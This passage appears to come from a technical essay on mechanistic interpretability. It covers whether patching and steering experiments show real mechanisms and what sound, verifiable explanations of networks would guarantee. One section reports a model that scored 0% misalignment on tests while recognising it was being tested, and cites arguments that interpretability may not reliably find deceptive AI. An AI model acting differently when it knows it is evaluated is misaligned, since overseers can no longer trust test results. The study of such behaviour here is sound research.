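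They then searched for the missing parts of Wang and colleagues' circuit. They chose 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular token position, such as the repeated name or the end of the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the network made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of them, and the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1%. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41%, and shifting the output toward the wrong name reached 20%. So the choice of additions made a difference, and the claim that nothing outside the original circuit matters is false.

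The object partly explains the errors, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected. With the added heads, the circuit newly reproduced 137 of the 225 errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would take from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of those prompts. Part of the effect runs through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the original circuit and normally steer the model away from the repeated name. In the original account, these heads respond only to the names. The added heads let information about the object change the S-inhibition heads' output, and the name movers then copy the wrong name.

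The extension also shows that faithfulness is not monotonic in a trained model. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors, but it had a net loss of agreement on 106 prompts that the model answers correctly. It still gave the right name on 56 prompts where the model gives the wrong one, so some of what it leaves out also affects the model's answers.

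## Whether an intervention shows that a mechanism exists

Most of the evidence that a component belongs in a circuit comes from ablation and patching. If changing a component's activation changes the output, researchers usually conclude that the network uses the component. This inference resembles must analysis, in which a bug finder proves that something happens by observing one run that the program can actually have. However, an intervention overwrites part of a run and may leave the network in a state that no input produces.

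In the network with three hidden units, for example, forcing h3 to 1 raises the output by 5, although no input in the domain activates h3. The experiment correctly measures the weight from h3 to the output, but it is a false positive if taken as evidence of a mechanism.

### What makes an intervention a witness

An intervention proves that a component does something on real inputs if it meets three conditions:

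- The component is active on some input in the domain.
- Replacing its activation there leaves the network in a reachable state, meaning one that another input in the domain produces.
- The output changes.

On the input (0, 1), zeroing h2 leaves all three hidden units at 0, the same state that the input (0, 0) produces, and the output falls from 1 to 0. This ablation is therefore a witness for h2. No experiment on h3 can meet the first condition.

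Hadad and colleagues define the reachable activation space as the set of activation lists, one entry per layer, that inputs in the domain produce. A patched run rarely matches a whole list, because the layers before the patch still hold the original input's values. Matching the activations that later layers take as input is enough, since nothing else can affect the output.

Replacing a whole layer always passes this test. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that copying every position of a layer from one prompt into a run on another prompt of the same length reproduces the rest of the first prompt's run exactly, so the experiment shows only that the two prompts get different answers. To locate a mechanism, the experimenter has to replace only part of a layer, which mixes activations from the two runs.

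### Mixing two real runs

Resample ablation seems safe because every value it inserts comes from a real input. The combination can still be unreachable. Let x lie in [0, 1], and let

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x)

d = ReLU(b − a)

y = a + d

Since a and b are always equal, d is always 0 and the whole output comes from a. The units b and d are a backup that would take over if a failed.

| Run | a | b | d | y |
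|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0, with b copied from the run on x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with a copied from the run on x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with a and b copied from the run on x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying b changes the output as much as changing the input does, so an experimenter would conclude that b does the whole computation. Because copying a changes nothing, the experimenter would also conclude that a plays no part, even though a supplies the output. Both experiments put the network in the same state, which no input can produce, and this leads to a false positive for b and a false negative for a.

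Mixing values from different runs, like interval analysis, can pair values of a and b that never occur together. So an effect found by mixing is more like a static analyser's alarm, which may be false, than like an observed crash.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Combining coordinates this way eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Such a box is also the only shape that intervals describe exactly.

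Mixed runs can also overshoot in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz took pairs of film reviews with opposite sentiment and copied only the states at the adjective and the verb from one review into the other. In two layers of Pythia-410m, this moved the answer 120% and 122% as far as swapping the whole review did. They found such an excess in only one of seven models.

### States that no prompt produces

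Some interventions do not use real activations. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that the result almost surely matches no prompt's activation. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the network's initial weights, and the proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU. Because prompts are countable, their activations fill almost none of the continuous activation space, so a shifted activation would match one of them only by coincidence. Even if the experimenter chooses the vector to force a match at one token position, the match almost surely fails at the next.

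They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small chat models. Their procedure succeeded every time with natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt. It searched only for prompts of the same length as the original.

The theorem covers only exact matches. By that standard, almost any tiny change to an activation makes it unreachable, even if the change doesn't affect anything the network does. Mishra and colleagues do not settle how close steered activations come to natural ones.

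Grant and colleagues therefore call a departure harmless if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. They add that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. The same departure may undermine a claim about one unit inside a layer without affecting a claim about the whole layer's output.

### The subspace-patching illusion

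A feature may be spread over many units, so researchers often patch a direction, a weighted combination of units, and leave the rest of the activation alone. A popular method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that patching it produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway. With the units renamed, their example is a network with a hidden layer (p, q, r) = (x, 0, x) and output

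y = 2q + r

The output does not depend on p. It does depend on q, but q is always 0 on real inputs, so only r affects the output there. Suppose we patch the direction that weights p and q equally, from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. The two runs differ by 4 in p and by 0 in q. Projecting this difference onto the patched direction gives 2 for each unit, so the patch adds 2 to both p and q. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. But q is now 2, a value it never takes on a real input.

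Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names.

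| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the later components they considered can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, but patching the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthens the model's original answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They concede that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

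Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They show that the direction everyone agrees is faithful also fails the test. In the small example, patching r alone from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5, as it should. But the output, with weights 0, 2 and 1, depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and r lies mostly outside it. Patching only the part of r along that direction gives 1.8, or 20% of the effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that such results are facts about the geometry of representations. They also interpret the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts.

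Their counterexample shows that the test can fail, but the two patches are still not equivalent. Patching r gives (1, 0, 5). The output depends only on q and r, which have the same values here, 0 and 5, as on the real input 5. The combined patch gives q = 2 and r = 1, which no input produces, so only patching r is a witness. This conclusion depends on treating the individual units as the network's parts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a rotated coordinate system the combined direction would take the role of r. They argue that the boundaries between parts are less arbitrary in real models, because attention heads and MLP layers do visibly different jobs.

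### How often learned patches mislead

Copying only the part of an activation along a learned direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation when the rest has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. For example, suppose the change between two runs is (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.207, and copying the rest would lower it by about 0.207. Training that rewards larger effects will find such directions whether or not they isolate a concept.

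One study compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. A site was one region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 sites (90%). At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. The effects at these sites were mostly small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of swapping the entire input.

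DAS's training objective accounts for most of the excess effect. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state is equivalent to swapping the input. There, DAS with its usual objective found directions whose median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of swapping the input, depending on the model. When DAS started from the same initial directions but was trained to match the true effect, the median difference from that effect was 3%. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept is inflated, since its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole activation.

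An effect that is too large does not reveal which pathway produced it. To find out, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted units work like h3. They are silent on every test prompt and fire only when an intervention pushes the network outside its natural range. Switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. In about 1.4 million interventions, the results differed by task:

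- When the model had to choose "he" or "she" for a noun such as "king", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly from planted pathways, provided the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges.
- When the model had to choose a singular or plural verb, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at telling false successes from genuine ones, because the false successes were closer to natural activations. A better test limits later neurons to the ranges they have on natural prompts and checks whether the answer stays the same. This test works well when individual neurons leave their ranges, but on the larger models it is unreliable when each neuron stays in range and only the combination is unnatural, as with a = 0 and b = 1 above.

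Planted pathways show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions. On the verb task, about 30% of its successes (49 of 154 in one setting) relied on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

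The 0.8% is hard to compare with Tanyel and Ayvaz's 4,300 sites. Liu and Chen's range test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and in a control experiment it detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that came from unnatural combinations. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that more than half of DAS's excess over whole-activation patching disappears when attention patterns are held fixed. Much of the excess therefore depends on attention patterns, which the range test does not check. Both results can be right, and the true rate of false positives is unknown.

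### Mechanisms that interventions miss

In the network with the backup, replacing a alone does not change the output on any input, so testing more inputs would not help. Something similar happens in trained models, such as GPT-2 small with its backup name movers. Makelov and colleagues mention such self-repair as a known source of false negatives, even when the experimenter patches whole components.

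Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the simplest form of redundancy, an OR gate, in the indirect-object task. They removed either one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For edges they had classified as OR, removing one had little effect, but removing two had a clear effect. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. The result for single OR edges is partly built in, because they had classified edges as OR if a search by removal missed them, so the damage from removing two is more informative.

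Testing every group of components for redundancy is impractical, but an experimenter who knows which component is the backup only needs to freeze that one. Holding the backup d at its natural value of 0 while replacing a with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The output is then computed from a = 0 and d = 0, as it is on the real input 0, so this experiment is a witness for a.

A strict measure of success can also miss a mechanism. Wu and colleagues trained DAS directions on the attention heads of one layer in GPT-2 small and counted how often patching produced the predicted name. The layer's combined output reached about 48%, but each head alone scored 0%. Two of the heads, which are S-inhibition heads in the published circuit, stayed below 20% together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across heads. But if a head that scores 0% alone can still contribute, then the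 MLP layer's score of 4.2% doesn't show whether that layer contributes. The comparison with patching the whole MLP activation is better evidence.

### Which results are must claims

An ablation that changes the output on a real prompt proves that the component matters there, if "matters" means that this ablation changes the output. But it cannot prove that the network ever uses the component to produce different outputs if the replacement value never occurs without the intervention. For example, zeroing a component that always outputs −1 can make the network's output much worse, even though the component carries no information about the input.

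| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Copying a whole layer from another prompt changes the answer | A must claim about the layer, but not about any part of it |
| A component is active on a real prompt, replacing its value changes the output, and another real prompt produces the same values in everything that later layers read | A must claim about the component |
| A component is active on a real prompt and ablating it changes the output, but no known prompt produces the resulting state | A must claim that the output there is sensitive to this ablation |
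| A steering vector, a learned direction or an arbitrary value changes the output, but no known prompt produces the resulting state | The network would respond in this way if it were in that state |
| Ablating one component changes nothing | The output is insensitive to this ablation on the inputs tested; the component may still be in use |

Few patching experiments on language models qualify for the second row, because exact matches are rare. A researcher can instead look for a prompt that activates the component and a similar one that does not, and check that the natural outputs differ as the patch predicts. This does not prove that the component causes the difference, since other activations will differ too, but it does show that the component is unlike h3, which no input activates.

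## What a sound explanation of a network would guarantee

A claim that a network never does something must hold on every input in a domain, and testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that. Sound program analyses support claims of this kind, and the same idea applies to explanations of neural networks with little change.

### A definition

Let D be the domain and M(x) the network's output on input x. An explanation E assigns each x in D a set E(x) of permitted outputs.

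soundness: M(x) ∈ E(x) for every x in D

A circuit with a tolerance δ fits this definition, and so does a rule in plain words if it is precise enough to determine a set. One such rule for the indirect-object task is "the model scores the name that occurs once above the name that occurs twice". This rule is unsound for GPT-2 small because the model scores the repeated name higher on a few prompts, each of which is a counterexample.

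If an explanation is sound, the network's output is always one of the outputs the explanation permits, so it has any property that all of them share. If some permitted outputs lack a property, the network's output may still have it on every input, as happens when a static analyser raises a false alarm.

The table compares four explanations of the network with three hidden units, where y = h1 + 10·h2 + 5·h3 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

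| Explanation | Sound? | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| y = x1 | No, because y = 1 on the input (0, 1) | Nothing reliably |
| y lies between x1 and x1 + 1 | Yes | y below 0 or above 2 |
| y = x1 if x2 ≤ 0.9; otherwise y lies between x1 and x1 + 1 | Yes | The same, and also y above 1 when x2 ≤ 0.9 |
| y can be anything | Yes | Nothing |

The first explanation is exact on 90% of inputs but gives no upper bound on y. The second proves that y never exceeds 2, even though it is exact on almost no inputs.

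### How close the logits have to be

For a language model, the property of interest is often which token gets the highest logit. Suppose someone has proved that every logit of a circuit is within d of the network's, on every prompt in the domain. Let m be the circuit's margin, meaning the gap between its highest logit and its second highest. The network's logit for the circuit's top token can be lower by at most d, and its logit for any other token can be higher by at most d. Therefore

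network's lead for that token ≥ m − 2d

The circuit and the network have the same top answer wherever the circuit's margin m is greater than 2d. For example, a circuit might give "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 12, a margin of 3. If d is 1, each of the network's logits is within 1 of the circuit's, so the network gives "Mary" at least 14 and "John" at most 13, and "Mary" is still its top answer. If d is 2, the network could give "Mary" 13 and "John" 14, which would make "John" its top answer.

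Bounding each logit separately can make the test require a larger margin than necessary. If the circuit's logits were all 5 lower than the network's, d would be 5 and the test would require a margin above 10, even though the two would always choose the same label. Bounding the gaps between logits is better because a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out. If no gap differs between the circuit and the network by more than e, a margin above e is enough. *FAME* does this by bounding the difference between each wrong label's score and the right label's.

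Language models often choose the next token at random, according to probabilities computed from the logits. Moving every logit by at most d can change a token's probability by a factor of at most e²ᵈ, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With d = 1 the factor is about 7.4, so a token with a probability of one in a million under the circuit has a probability of at most about 7.4 in a million under the network. A claim that the model never outputs a token then has to be replaced by a claim that the token's probability never exceeds a stated limit.

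Like the tolerance δ, d has to hold on the worst prompt, so an average score cannot establish it. The circuit's confidence cannot establish it either. On the necklace prompt that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the circuit confidently predicts the wrong name, so at least one logit there differs from the model's by half the circuit's margin or more. *FAME* similarly notes that a guarantee for a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that researchers analyze in place of the original, need not hold for the original. A circuit is such a surrogate, and a proved d would allow conclusions about the circuit to transfer to the model.

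### Outputs and internal steps

An explanation can be right about every output and wrong about how the network computes it. In the earlier network with a backup, units a and b both copy the input x, and the backup takes over only if a fails. Two explanations of this network might be:

- Unit a carries x to the output, and the backup stays at 0.
- Unit b carries x to the output through the backup, and a stays at 0.

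Both explanations allow only one output, x, so both are sound about outputs. The second is wrong about the steps, because a always equals x and the backup never activates. It also wrongly predicts that deleting b would reduce the output to 0.

To cover internal steps, an explanation could assign a permitted set to each internal value it mentions, as well as to the output. To be internally sound, it must also correctly describe how each value is computed. "Unit b equals x, and the output equals b" gives the correct values of b and the output on every input, but its second step is wrong because the output doesn't depend on b unless unit a fails. Each step must use the same values as the corresponding part of the network, and for all permitted values of these, that part's actual result must be permitted too. As in program analysis, steps that meet this condition can be chained together, so the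 explanation is also sound about outputs.

The kind of soundness a researcher needs depends on the claim. "The model never outputs this password" is only about outputs, but "the model chooses the name without using the object" is about internal steps.

### What soundness leaves open

The explanation "any output is possible" is sound but has no precision. A copy of the network is sound and perfectly precise, but as hard to understand as the original. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of soundness unless they also know how precise and how simple the explanation is.

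A sound explanation need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues built a six-component network from exclusive ors in which two circuits with no shared components each reproduce the network exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a similar case in *Evaluating Explanations*. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms that both appeared valid. Both accounts could be sound about the model's outputs, but at most one can be right about its internal steps.

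Soundness also does not confirm the names people give to features. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, Gao and colleagues identified a number that detects quotes. A proof about the circuit's output would be just as valid if they had called that number "unit 7". The label is a separate claim, which can be checked in this case because a short program can recognise quotation marks. Nobody has a comparable test for a label such as "deception", so a verifier could not check it.

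Finally, the guarantee holds only within the domain. In the network with three hidden units, y = h1 + 10·h2 is exact on the original domain but wrong when both inputs are 2, because h3 is active there.

### Abductive explanations

Formal explainable AI already has explanations that meet the definition, though they concern input features rather than internal components. One kind is the abductive explanation, a minimal version of the sufficient explanations described earlier. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, introduced the approach to machine learning. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives a compact definition. If a classifier φ assigns input x to class y, a set H of features is an abductive explanation when

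(a) φ(x′) = y for every input x′ that agrees with x on H

(b) no smaller subset of H satisfies (a)

Condition (a) is soundness on the domain of inputs that agree with x on H, with y as the only permitted output. Condition (b) is needed because only x itself agrees with x on every feature, so the set of all features always satisfies (a).

Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two integers and predicts class 2 if both are zero or less, and class 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it predicts class 1. "The first number is 3" is enough to guarantee this, and so is "the second number is 2", so the prediction has two minimal explanations. Each covers infinitely many inputs, but neither covers (4, −1), where the model predicts class 1 for much the same reason.

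Their algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For each feature, a solver searches for an input that matches x on the other remaining features but belongs to another class. If none exists, the algorithm drops the feature. This takes one query per feature, and the order in which features are tried determines which minimal explanation the algorithm finds. Finding the smallest explanation is harder and can take exponentially many queries.

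*FAME* warns that features that each pass a separate test may not be safe to drop together. In the two-integer example, either number can be dropped if the other is kept, but dropping both removes the guarantee. Circuits have the same problem when components matter jointly but not individually.

For images, the explanations are often large. *FAME* reports results for a convolutional network that reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where each free pixel may vary within a small range. An earlier tool, VERIX+, fixed 160 pixels on average and took 57 seconds per image. The new method fixed 122 in under 6 seconds. Its bounds are over-approximate, so the fixed pixels guarantee the prediction, but some may be unnecessary. A final run of the exact tool reduced the average to 114.

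The guarantee applies only to the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a model can assign very different confidence to two inputs that satisfy the same explanation.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that people can recognise, which makes explanations easier to read but dependent on correct labels. It also defines contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction when altered. One altered image is enough to show that a set can change the prediction, so that part is a must claim, whereas an abductive explanation makes a universal claim.

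### Circuit stability and formal verification

A circuit that a model reuses on many inputs might seem to support claims about all inputs without a proof for each input. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares this with formally verifying an algorithm, which does not require checking every input-output pair. Sun suggests that because a model can apply one circuit to infinitely many examples, the circuit's consistency could predict performance more robustly than testing examples one by one.

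To measure consistency, Sun removes each edge of the model's graph and scores its importance by the average change in performance over a distribution of examples. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, scores the edges for each subtask, and compares the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical. The model counts as stable if the average correlation exceeds a threshold for every division considered.

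The scores are averages over examples, and the stability measure averages over subtasks, so stability is a distributional property and rare subtasks have little influence on it. In the network with three hidden units, suppose we split the domain at x1 = 0.5. On both halves h1 has the largest average effect, h2 a small one and h3 none, so the rank correlation is 1, yet the explanation y = x1 still fails on the input (0, 1). The scores also measure only how much each edge matters, but a verifier would need to know what the edges compute to derive outputs for untested inputs.

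Sun's main experiment tested Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into roughly five families with similar edge rankings. The families differed depending on whether the longer number came first, and these differences in circuits predicted differences in accuracy. The model got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first.

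But reusing a circuit did not make the answers reliable. In one family of problems, where the two numbers were equally long, accuracy fell from 94% at two digits to 22% at eight. Sun's evidence supports using stability to estimate performance, which is what the paper proposes. Justifying the comparison with verification would require a proof that the circuit adds correctly at every length in the domain, and a bound on what the rest of the model can change.

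### Whether soundness is the right demand

Some researchers consider guarantees like these the wrong goal for interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the field as a science, in which experiments can falsify an explanation but never prove it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), attributes the field's practical successes to understanding that is useful but highly incomplete. The team now prefers to judge methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress toward the real goal.

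Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Its model Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Strictly, this shows only how the model behaves when steered, since there may be no prompt that produces the same internal state. The result was still a good reason to distrust the 0%, and it didn't require a universal claim about the model's internals.

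The 0% score also shows why people want universal claims. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviors because they do not understand the mechanisms inside their models. "The model never does this on any input in the domain" is a universal claim, and no number of partial insights or passed tests can establish it. Anyone who makes it needs a sound argument or has to present it as a conjecture. A claim that the behavior is rare needs less support, and probabilistic standards for explanations are meant for such claims.

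The argument from empirical science is also limited, because a trained network, unlike a cell or a gas, is a mathematical function whose full definition researchers have. A claim about its outputs on a stated domain can therefore be proved in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves see promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation to shorten a proof about a model's performance. Whether the stated domain includes the inputs that people will send remains an empirical question.

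Feasibility is the more serious objection. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard. He asks whether it would require understanding 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. By the definition above, no percentage is enough by itself, because the missing 0.01% could contain the deceptive behavior. A guarantee requires a bound on how much the missing part can change the output.

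To get around this, one commenter on the post proposed running only the 99.9% that people understand and leaving out the rest. The explanation would then replace the network, so it would no longer have to match the network and would only need to work well enough to be useful. Another commenter agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they address. Nanda worried that many pieces that make sense individually could still combine into something unexpected.

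Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, is more optimistic. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defends the goal of fully understanding networks, though he says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. He proposes making progress on weaker metrics and tightening them over time. A commenter objected that a perfect answer to any question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

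That is also true of a sound explanation, but a sound explanation doesn't have to describe the hidden structure. Interval arithmetic proved that h3 is always 0 without explaining what h3 is for. A sound explanation can treat most of a network as a source of bounded error and describe only the rest, if the bounds are tight enough. Nobody has produced bounds that tight for a large language model's circuits.

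Another way to support absence claims would be to list every feature in a model and check each one for safety. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* argues that this plan depends on a strong and probably false assumption about how models represent information. If the list leaves anything out, checking every entry does not show that the model is safe.

### Sound except for stated exclusions

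Where full soundness is impractical, program analysts often settle for soundiness, a term introduced by Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015). They report that every realistic tool they knew of for analyzing whole programs deliberately makes some unsound choices. A soundy analysis over-approximates everything except a few language features that experts know to be difficult.

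A standard case is JavaScript's eval, which runs text as code. A sound analyser that cannot determine the text would have to assume that eval might do anything, which usually makes the results too imprecise to use. Many tools therefore treat eval as doing nothing unless they can determine the text. This is a large omission, because most JavaScript programs above a certain size use eval.

Livshits and colleagues accept such choices but object to hiding them. They ask authors to identify the exclusions, explain their general implications, and measure how much they matter on the programs under study, for example by comparing the analysis with what the programs do when they run. A claim that an analysis is "sound except for feature X" is of little use to a reader if nearly every real program contains X.

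A paper on circuits could follow the same practice. A statement for an imaginary circuit that closes quotation marks might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We prove that, for every Python line of at most 16 tokens from our listed vocabulary, the gap between the logits of the two closing marks differs by at most 0.8 between the circuit and the full model. Wherever the circuit prefers one mark by more than 0.8, the model prefers it too. In the circuit, we replace all other components with their mean activations, which are listed in the appendix. We exclude lines with escaped or nested quotation marks, and we ignore rounding error. In a sample of 10,000 lines of real code that met the length and vocabulary limits, 6% contained an excluded construction. We tested 500 of these excluded lines, and the largest difference we observed was 2.3, though others could be larger. The proof covers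 only outputs, so our description of one neuron as a quote detector rests on 200 examples instead.

The first paragraph makes a universal claim and lists everything needed to test it. Readers can use the second to judge how often the guarantee applies. A developer whose code has many escaped quotation marks would know not to rely on the guarantee, and anyone planning to edit the model would know that the internal steps are unproved.

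No one can make such a statement yet about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, because no one has proved a useful tolerance for it on a useful domain. Listing exclusions would not make the explanation "soundy", a word Livshits and colleagues reserve for analyses with a sound core. A paper on the circuit could still state the prompt templates, the ablation, the average error and the worst error found, which would make the explanation a well-documented claim about a distribution of prompts.

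## Abstract interpretation as a standard for mechanistic explanations

Program analysts prove that an analysis is sound by proving it for each operation separately. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) apply this method to neural networks. They want an explanation to match the network at every internal step as well as in its final answer, and they express this as four axioms that researchers can test on data. They consider it ideal for the explanation and the network to agree on every input, but much too strong a requirement in practice, so each axiom only has to hold with high probability.

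### Two programs with matching steps

Palumbo and colleagues treat the network and its explanation as two programs. The network works on lists of numbers, and the explanation works on symbols that people can read, such as words or true/false values. The analyst cuts both into the same number of steps, for instance one per layer, and supplies two functions for each step:

- α, the abstraction function, translates the network's activations after that step into symbols. It resembles a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from activations.
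- γ, the concretization function, translates symbols back into activations.

In a hypothetical network that consists only of the circuit Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks, step 1 computes a number at the opening mark, and step 2 turns that number into a closing mark. The explanation is "identify the kind of mark, then repeat it". After step 1, α returns "double" if the number is positive and "single" if it is negative. In the other direction, γ could turn "double" into the number's average value for double marks.

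In program analysis, α maps a set of values to a description, and γ maps a description to the set of all values that fit it. Here, α maps one list of activations to one symbol, and γ maps a symbol to one representative list of activations. The explanation therefore gives a single answer at each step instead of a range of answers.

### The four axioms

Let M(x) be the network's final output, which has to be discrete, such as its top token. For each step i, let

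- aᵢ(x) be the network's activations after step i,
- hᵢ be the explanation's own step i,
- sᵢ(x) be the symbols the explanation reaches after i steps when it starts from the input,
- restᵢ be the part of the network that comes after step i.

Each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, at every step, for inputs x drawn from a named distribution:

prefix equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ(x)) = sᵢ(x)

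component equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁(x)))

prefix replaceability: M(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ(x)))

component replaceability: M(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁(x)))))

The equivalence axioms compare the explanation's internal states with the network's. For prefix equivalence, the explanation runs from the beginning. For component equivalence, it starts from the network's actual state before step i and performs only that step. The replaceability axioms require the final output to stay the same after an intervention that uses γ to write the explanation's result into the network, either for all the steps so far or for one step.

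Suppose the quotation-mark network misclassifies an opening single mark as double and then closes the string with a double mark. Step 2 satisfies component equivalence because it outputs the same kind of mark it received from step 1. It fails prefix equivalence because the explanation, when run from the original text, predicts a single mark.

### How errors add up

An explanation can pass the component axioms at every step and still be wrong overall. Its state after a step is right if its previous state was right and the new step is also right on that input. The failure rate can therefore grow by at most ε per step:

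failure rate after i steps ≤ i × ε

With 20 steps and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If each step fails on a different 5% of inputs and no later step corrects the error, the explanation is wrong on every input. If the failures were independent, all 20 steps would be right on about 36% of inputs.

For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues can derive even this weak bound only by assuming that γ exactly reverses α and that every step of the network is invertible. A ReLU unit is not invertible because it turns every negative number into zero. They conclude that analysts have to test the prefix axioms directly.

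### Estimating ε

To estimate ε, the analyst runs the test inputs and counts the violations. If the inputs are independent draws from the distribution, the count follows a binomial distribution. Palumbo and colleagues report a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the largest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few violations. With no violations in N tests, the bound solves

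(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05

which gives about 3/N. For 80,000 tests, it is 0.0000374. Each bound has its own 5% risk of being too low, so the risk that at least one of a dozen is too low can be higher.

### A network that solves logic problems

Their main case study is a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting x0 to true and the other two variables to false does this. Palumbo and colleagues generated random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. Their model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

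Their explanation has three steps:

1. The first block reads the formula as a list of clauses.
2. The second block, up to the hidden neurons of its MLP, tries out particular assignments. Five variables allow 32 assignments, and 34 of the layer's 512 neurons matter.
3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

After step 1, α compares the activations at the end of each clause with a reference vector for every possible clause and picks the clause whose vector is closest. After step 2, it records which of the 34 neurons are above 0.5.

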